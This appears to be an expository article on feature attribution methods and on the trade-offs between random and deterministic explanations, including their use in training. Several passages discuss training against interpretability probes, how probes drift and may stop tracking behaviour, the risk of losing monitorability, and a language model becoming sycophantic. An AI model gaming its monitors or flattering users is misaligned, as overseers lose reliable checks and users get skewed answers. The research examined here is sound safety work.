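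On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a training step with two images took 1.12 seconds and 14.57 GB of memory using expected gradients with 32 references, compared with 0.0086 seconds and 4.21 GB using the new method. Using one reference would avoid most of the extra time but give noisier scores.

To qualify, a network must have no bias terms, use only activation functions whose output scales with their input, and output zero when every input is zero. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, removing the biases reduced ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among its five best guesses) from 92.56% to 91.12%. Two older networks lost less than one percentage point.

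Standard transformers, the networks behind today's language models, don't qualify even without biases, because their attention layers use softmax, a function whose output doesn't double when its inputs double.

Since basic relevance propagation gives the same scores as this method in suitable ReLU networks, the experiment is also the closest evidence on how a method like DLBacktrace might work in training. In other networks, relevance propagation could make training unstable. In the earlier example, where an output unit's contributions of 6.00 and −5.99 nearly cancel, the first score was 600. Reducing a penalty on that score requires calculating how fast the score changes with the total, which is 6/0.01² = 60,000. Unless the developer limits the size of updates, a single borderline prediction could then dominate an update, and it would do so in the same way on every run.

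### Comparing random and deterministic penalties

More recent experiments don't consistently favour either kind of penalty. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, represent a concept as a direction in a model's internal activity and penalise the output for depending on it.

In one experiment, an image model learned to tell landbirds from waterbirds using photographs in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird was on water, so it could succeed using only the background. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Of several penalties then tried at a middle layer, a random one, which swaps the background's value with that of another example, raised this accuracy to 93.8%. A deterministic one, gradient times input, raised it to 85.9%.

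The ranking reversed when Fel and colleagues tried to stop a language model from becoming more sycophantic, which they measured by how often it changed its answer after a user objected. Gradient times input kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved nearly all the benefits of the training, while the random penalties did not work well.

The choice of direction also mattered. In a version of the bird experiment with most of the network frozen, the same deterministic penalty reached about 90% with a direction based on the average difference between land and water backgrounds, but only about 80% with a direction taken from a classifier that detected the background.

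A deterministic penalty can also improve the explanations much more than the model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually revealed the right label. They penalised plain gradients that fell outside the clothing, or trained the gradients to match its outline. These penalties improved the average match between the attribution scores and the clothing by up to 14 percentage points. But when the shortcuts no longer predicted the label, the penalties raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothing, which uses no attribution scores, raised it by up to 4.8 points.

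One possible reason is that a plain gradient describes the model at a single point. The gradient for a feature can be zero at every training example while the model still responds strongly to that feature nearby. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) therefore penalises the scores throughout a region around each example. The method outperformed earlier ones on every dataset tested and could correct shortcuts with only 20% of the training examples annotated.

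### Rewards from explanations

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to give answers that earn high rewards. A language model often gets one reward for a whole answer, so the reward doesn't show which words deserve credit. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses SHAP and LIME scores to divide the reward among the words. Because these scores are noisy, it also tunes how it uses them. *SCAR* (2025) divides the reward using approximate Shapley values for words or longer phrases.

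Noise is easier to tolerate in a reward than in a squared penalty. In basic reinforcement learning, the size of an update is proportional to the reward, so a reward that is randomly 1 or 3 has the same average effect as a steady reward of 2. This doesn't hold for methods that select the best of several answers, because noise can make a mediocre answer score highest.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, used probes to teach Gemma 3 12B, an open language model from Google, to correct its own false claims. They had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample of Gemma's claims with web searches, then trained probes to predict the results from Gemma's internal activity.

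1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the model in training has to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. A further probe rates the retraction or correction by reading the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.
4. The reward is this rating multiplied by scores for legibility and relevance.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made its later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The system also chose the best of 32 candidate corrections each time. According to *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's web summary of the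 research, inserting corrections written by the untrained model already reduced later false claims by 24.9 points. The 58% reduction therefore reflects the complete system more than what the model learned from the reward.

The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it hadn't become more accurate by saying less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard tests changed by no more than about one point, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two. The main weakness is that Gemini provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, although the team also checked examples by hand.

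Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps, and estimated that Gemini with web searches would have cost about $344,000. The probes and the copy of Gemma never change, so the probe rating for a given piece of text is repeatable, apart from rounding. But the team did not compare the probe reward with a noisier one, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeatability helped.

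### Repeatable readings can go out of date

A fixed probe is less reliable on the model being trained than on a frozen copy. Suppose a model represents a concept in the direction (1, 0), and a probe reads the first number. A concept with strength 5 appears as (5, 0), so the reading is 5. If training rotates the direction to (0.6, 0.8), the same strength appears as (3, 4) and the reading falls to 3, no matter how many times the probe is run.

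This drift can be fast. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model performed almost at chance after the model had trained for 1,500 more steps. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed sparse autoencoder to a language model throughout reinforcement learning. The overlap between the features active during training and those active in the original model fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716, although the autoencoder reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as before.

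One solution is to refit the probe as the model changes. In the bird experiment, the network began to represent the background in a new direction when the penalty stayed fixed on the old one. When Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. However, readings at steps 100 and 1,000 may then use different directions, so a developer can't directly compare them.

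A frozen copy of the model always produces the same internal activity for the same text, even as training changes the original. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared using a frozen copy with using the changing model in a method that adjusts rewards based on internal activity. The trained model won 90.8% of comparisons on a standard benchmark with the frozen copy and 87.1% with the changing model.

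Some safety researchers have a more basic objection to training on internal readings. Training reinforces whatever improves the reading, so the reading may gradually become less informative about the behaviour it was meant to measure. Developers would then lose a tool for checking the model.

Prasad and colleagues reply that with a frozen copy, the trained model can affect its reward only through the text it writes. They also found that their reward probes still worked about as well on the trained model's own activity, though they accept that longer training might change this. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing, but says that keeping the tools from becoming stale is an unsolved challenge.

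Other studies support parts of both positions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that probes held fixed while reading the changing model soon stopped tracking its behaviour well. Continuously refitted probes improved behaviour, and newly trained probes could still detect the unwanted property afterwards. But when Fel and colleagues revisited one of these experiments, rewards from a frozen copy of the model worked better than continuously refitted probes. A fixed probe's readings are repeatable whether or not they still track the behaviour, so determinism can't answer the objection.

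### Decisions that don't average out

Some training decisions happen only once. SCAR mentions earlier work that used Shapley values to refine datasets and to prune models by removing parts of them. If noise leads a developer to remove the wrong unit or training example, later steps can't cancel the mistake, although the rest of the network may learn to compensate for a missing unit.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 good examples with a true score of 0 and 100 bad ones with a true score of 0.3. Each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a developer removes the 100 examples with the highest estimates. About 37 of those removed will be good, so about 37 bad ones will stay in the dataset. Taking four times as many samples per score would halve the standard deviation, and the developer would then remove only about one good example and miss about one bad one. Fixing the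 seed would only make the developer remove the same good examples each time.

A repeatable score can also work poorly as a filter. Fel and colleagues used a probe to remove 30,000 pairs of answers from the data that had made their language model sycophantic, but sycophancy fell only slightly. The words that activated the probe most strongly looked much like those that activated random directions.

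Noise can also end a training run too early. If a team stops training when an unwanted feature's score falls below a threshold, each noisy check is another chance to stop by mistake, just as repeated checks cause false alerts in a live system. Averaging the last ten readings would make this much less likely. If the readings use random references, the team can also keep the same references at every checkpoint, so that much of the error cancels when it compares checkpoints.

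Repeatability is most useful for debugging. When a run goes wrong, engineers can return to a saved checkpoint and replay the steps that followed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends recording internal readings during reinforcement learning, including a check every 25 to 50 steps for drift from the original model's general behaviour. If a replay gives different readings, engineers need to know whether the model changed or only the random draws did.

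A deterministic explanation method removes one source of variation from a replay, but the order of the data, the model's sampled answers and rounding on the hardware can still change. A team that trains with expected gradients can reproduce its random references by saving the state of the random number generator with each checkpoint. Without the saved state, a replay with k = 1 will draw different references, apply different penalties and gradually produce a different model.

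## Is a repeatable explanation a more accurate one?

Not necessarily. If φ is the target quantity and φ̂ is the score from one run, the average squared error over many runs is

E[(φ̂ − φ)²] = (E[φ̂] − φ)² + Var(φ̂)

The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance between runs. A deterministic method has no variance, but its bias can be any size.

In the running example with baseline (1, 0), the target for x₁ is 1.5. A program that draws one random order returns 0 or 3, so it has no bias and a variance of 2.25. A program that ignores the model and always returns 0 has no variance and a squared bias of 1.5², which is also 2.25. The two programs are equally inaccurate, although the second would pass any test of repeatability. Averaging a hundred random orders reduces the first program's expected squared error to 0.0225, but averaging repeated runs of the second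 leaves its squared error at 2.25.

A repeatable explanation is also accurate when it comes from an exact calculation, such as running KernelSHAP on every subset of features, but a deterministic shortcut can introduce a large bias. For example, KernelSHAP restricted to its first layer of subsets is deterministic, but its scores for one credit card model had almost no relation to the exact ones.

Even a score with no error can mislead, because the target quantity may not be what the user wanted to know.

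### Scrambling the model's weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the weight-scrambling test that DLBacktrace's loan benchmark seems to have used. They scrambled the weights of image classifiers, from the output back toward the input, and checked whether the attribution scores changed.

Plain gradients changed when the network's layers were scrambled. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not change, however many layers were scrambled. Its pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model. Guided backpropagation is perfectly repeatable because it uses no random draws. In a related test, SmoothGrad, which uses random draws, gave substantially different scores for networks trained on correct labels and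 networks trained on shuffled ones.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they took the signs of the scores into account, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

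This happens because both methods multiply by the input. A pixel with a value of 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the weights are (if the baseline is also zero). A pixel 50 times brighter than another gets the larger absolute score unless its gradient is at least 50 times smaller. Basic relevance propagation equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases, so it shares this weakness. A monitor that tracks absolute scores from such a method may partly be tracking input size.

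A test like this can rule a method out but can't show that it is accurate. A program could use the network's weights as the seed for a random number generator and return the numbers as scores. These scores would be the same on every run and change completely if anyone scrambled the weights, but would explain nothing.

Later work disputes whether the test can rule methods out. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced different pictures for trained networks than for a random one. A likely explanation is that a picture of the important pixels has little room to change when the photograph shows a single object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*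 (2021) found that scrambling the weights affected the results of every method it tested that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified, so the remaining doubt mostly concerns methods that alter the gradients, such as guided backpropagation.

### Exact scores that don't answer the question

Suppose two models each take one input, z, and we explain their outputs at z = 2 with a baseline of 0.

- Model A outputs z.
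- Model B outputs 3z until z reaches 1, then 4 − z.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so SHAP and integrated gradients give z a score of 2 in both. But raising z slightly raises A's output and lowers B's. If z were an applicant's savings and the output their chance of a loan, the applicant would need opposite advice under the two models despite the same score. More computation wouldn't distinguish the models, because 2 is already the exact score. The plain gradient does distinguish them, since it is 1 for A and −1 for B.

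Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turn this kind of example into a general theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the reference data. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

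The theorem concerns questions about how the output changes when one feature moves within some range around its current value. For any rule that answers such a question from the scores alone,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of being right when the true answer is yes and when it is no. A coin flip scores 0.5 on each, so it already reaches the limit. The proof shows that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. This requires a flexible type of model, such as a reasonably large ReLU network, and reference data that include values outside the range in question.

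This worst-case result proves that nobody can guarantee SHAP scores will be useful without further assumptions. The scores may still be useful for a typical trained network, and they still divide the difference between the output and the baseline output, as designed. The result doesn't cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME. It also doesn't directly cover DLBacktrace, which uses no separate reference data and can leave part of the output assigned to the biases.

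Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. They checked how well each method could predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. So on some tasks, SmoothGrad and LIME, which use random draws, were more accurate than integrated gradients, which uses none. The questions were about small changes near the input, which suits those two methods.

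Their suggested remedy is to query the model directly. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, try n random values of the feature near its current one and check whether any of them changes the output by more than ε. This never gives a false alarm, and it detects real sensitivity with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the feature may move and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. For ten features that can move together, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The test relies on random draws, yet it comes with a guarantee that exact SHAP scores lack.

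Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different limit, on explanations across retraining. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on the first, and another run a model that relies mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change between runs, unless it ranks the two features equally. Exact calculation doesn't prevent this, because the models themselves differ. They found unstable rankings on 68% of 77 public datasets.

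Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%. But the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, and someone who was refused a loan needs an explanation of the particular model used in that decision.

### What a fixed seed does to the error

Fixing the seed makes a sampling method repeatable without making it more accurate. In the running example, a program that draws one order with a fixed seed might return 3 for x₁ every time, which gives it a variance of 0 and a bias of 1.5. Averaged over all the seeds the developer might have picked, the squared error is still 2.25. Fixing the seed turns the variance into bias, so the developer can no longer detect the error by rerunning the program.

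An example from Mahale shows how misleading one fixed random draw can be. An AI agent retrieves a value, which is 0 or 1. A later step copies this value 90% of the time and reverses it 10% of the time, and the outcome is the average of the two values. Over all random draws, changing the retrieved value from 0 to 1 raises the outcome by 0.9 on average. With the draws fixed, the effect is 1 if the later step copies the value and 0 if it reverses it, because the two changes cancel. An investigator who replays a reversed run will find no effect every time, which is correct for that run, but would be wrong to conclude that the retrieval doesn't matter in general.

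Someone also has to choose the seed. In the earlier example, each run had a 36% chance of putting an applicant's top two reasons in the wrong order. A lender that preferred the weaker reason could try five seeds and have an 89% chance of finding at least one that put it first. The choice of reference data offers similar freedom. DLBacktrace has the advantage of needing neither a seed nor reference data, although its users still choose between its default and contrastive modes. An organisation that uses a sampling method can get part of the same protection by publishing a rule for setting the seed in advance, such as calculating it from the application number.

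A seed also can't control differences in batch size and hardware. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), these differences changed the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model by up to nine percentage points.

Removing randomness can make a system repeat a bad choice. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared three AI agents that operate computers, with and without random sampling of their outputs. Without sampling, the share of tasks completed on all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one agent and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third.

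### Reporting the spread

An explanation method can report the variation instead of hiding it. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) extended LIME and KernelSHAP to give each score a credible interval, a range that contains the right value with, say, 95% probability if the method's assumptions hold. In one example from the COMPAS data, the intervals from 100 perturbed inputs overlapped so much that it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 inputs, one feature clearly came first. The method can also estimate from a small first batch how many more inputs it needs for an interval of a chosen width.

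Slack and colleagues separately measure how badly the linear surrogate fits the model. They prove that with more samples, the uncertainty about the scores shrinks to zero, while the uncertainty from the poor fit converges to the surrogate's bias. In the running example, for example, LIME's surrogate can't reproduce the term u₁u₂. With 5,000 draws, its coefficients vary by only about 0.02 between runs, but its predictions typically miss the model's output by about 1.

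The formula for the intervals treats this misfit as random noise whose size depends only on each perturbed input's weight. But in the running example, the misfit grows with distance from the input. With 100 equally weighted draws, the formula would give a standard deviation of 0.10 for each coefficient, when the real figure is 0.17. A nominal 95% interval would contain the right value in only about three-quarters of runs.

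Rerunning the explanation with new seeds avoids that assumption but takes more compute. Hwang and colleagues treat any single SHAP result as one draw from a distribution. They point out that the evaluation by Slack and colleagues didn't cover disagreement about rankings, which are what most readers of an explanation look at. But a few reruns give only a rough estimate of how stable a ranking is. If a feature ranks first in 80% of runs, five runs will still all put it first about a third of the time.

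In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that bitwise determinism, where every run produces exactly the same bits, is neither necessary nor sufficient for evaluating a language model reliably. If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a deterministic test can return the same safe answer on every run, but 16 random samples have a 15% chance of including at least one harmful answer. In their experiments, many models that looked nearly safe under deterministic testing gave a harmful answer to 10% to 30% of attack prompts when allowed 16 or 32 tries.

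This argument only partly carries over to attribution scores. Users of a language model receive random answers, so the spread of those answers is part of the behaviour under test. The spread of SHAP scores from sampling subsets is a property of the estimate and would disappear with enough computation, so it is worth reporting as an error bar but not worth preserving.

### When someone needs one number

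Automatic thresholds and audits both require a single number, which for an audit must be recorded. Joshi and colleagues accept that determinism is valuable for debugging, some audits and checking that an update hasn't broken anything. For example, *GroundEval* (2026) scores AI agents without any random step, so if a new version of an agent gets a different score on the same task, the agent's behaviour must have changed.

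An organisation can meet these needs and still report the spread. It can fix the seeds and reference data, record the resulting score, publish the noise floor next to it, and avoid acting on any difference smaller than that floor.

Suppose a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across runs, and its score for the same case is 0.30 before a model update and 0.45 after it. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.10 × √2, or about 0.14, so noise alone produces a difference of no more than 0.28 in 95% of comparisons. The observed change of 0.15 is within that range, so the organisation shouldn't act on it. With single runs, it would detect a real change of this size only about 19% of the time.

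If it averages 25 independent runs on each side, the standard deviation of each average falls to 0.10/√25 = 0.02, and the floor falls to about 0.055. The change of 0.15 is now well above it. The average is also repeatable if the organisation always uses the same list of 25 seeds. (A system that checks 20 features this way should still expect about one false alert per check, because each has a 5% chance of passing the floor by luck. Raising the floor to 0.093 would cut that chance to 0.1%.)

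Using the same seeds before and after the update can cancel some of the noise, but the organisation then has to measure the noise floor differently, because rerunning an unchanged case with the same seed always gives a difference of zero. The organisation should instead calculate the change for each seed and see how much those changes vary.

In Patel's census experiment, one KernelSHAP explanation took about 2.5 seconds. At that speed, 25 runs for each case take just over a minute, and explaining 10,000 cases takes about a week instead of the seven hours needed with one run each.

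More runs also don't reduce bias. For example, if the fixed reference data are 100 random rows, the error from choosing those rows stays in every run. The table shows the typical total error (the square root of the average squared error) when the bias is 0.05.

| Runs averaged | Standard deviation | Typical total error | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.112 | 2.5 seconds |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.071 | 10 seconds |
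| 25 | 0.02 | 0.054 | 63 seconds |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.051 | 250 seconds |

A single run of a deterministic method with a bias of 0.04 would be more accurate than any of the four rows, while one with a bias of 0.15 would be less accurate than a single noisy run. The noise floor is zero for both methods, so it can't be used to distinguish them, just as reruns didn't reveal the error from K-means backgrounds. To measure the bias, an organisation has to compare the method's scores with the target quantity, for example by calculating exact values for a small sample of cases. Going from 25 runs to 100 takes three extra minutes per case and barely reduces the error, so that time would be better used for this comparison.
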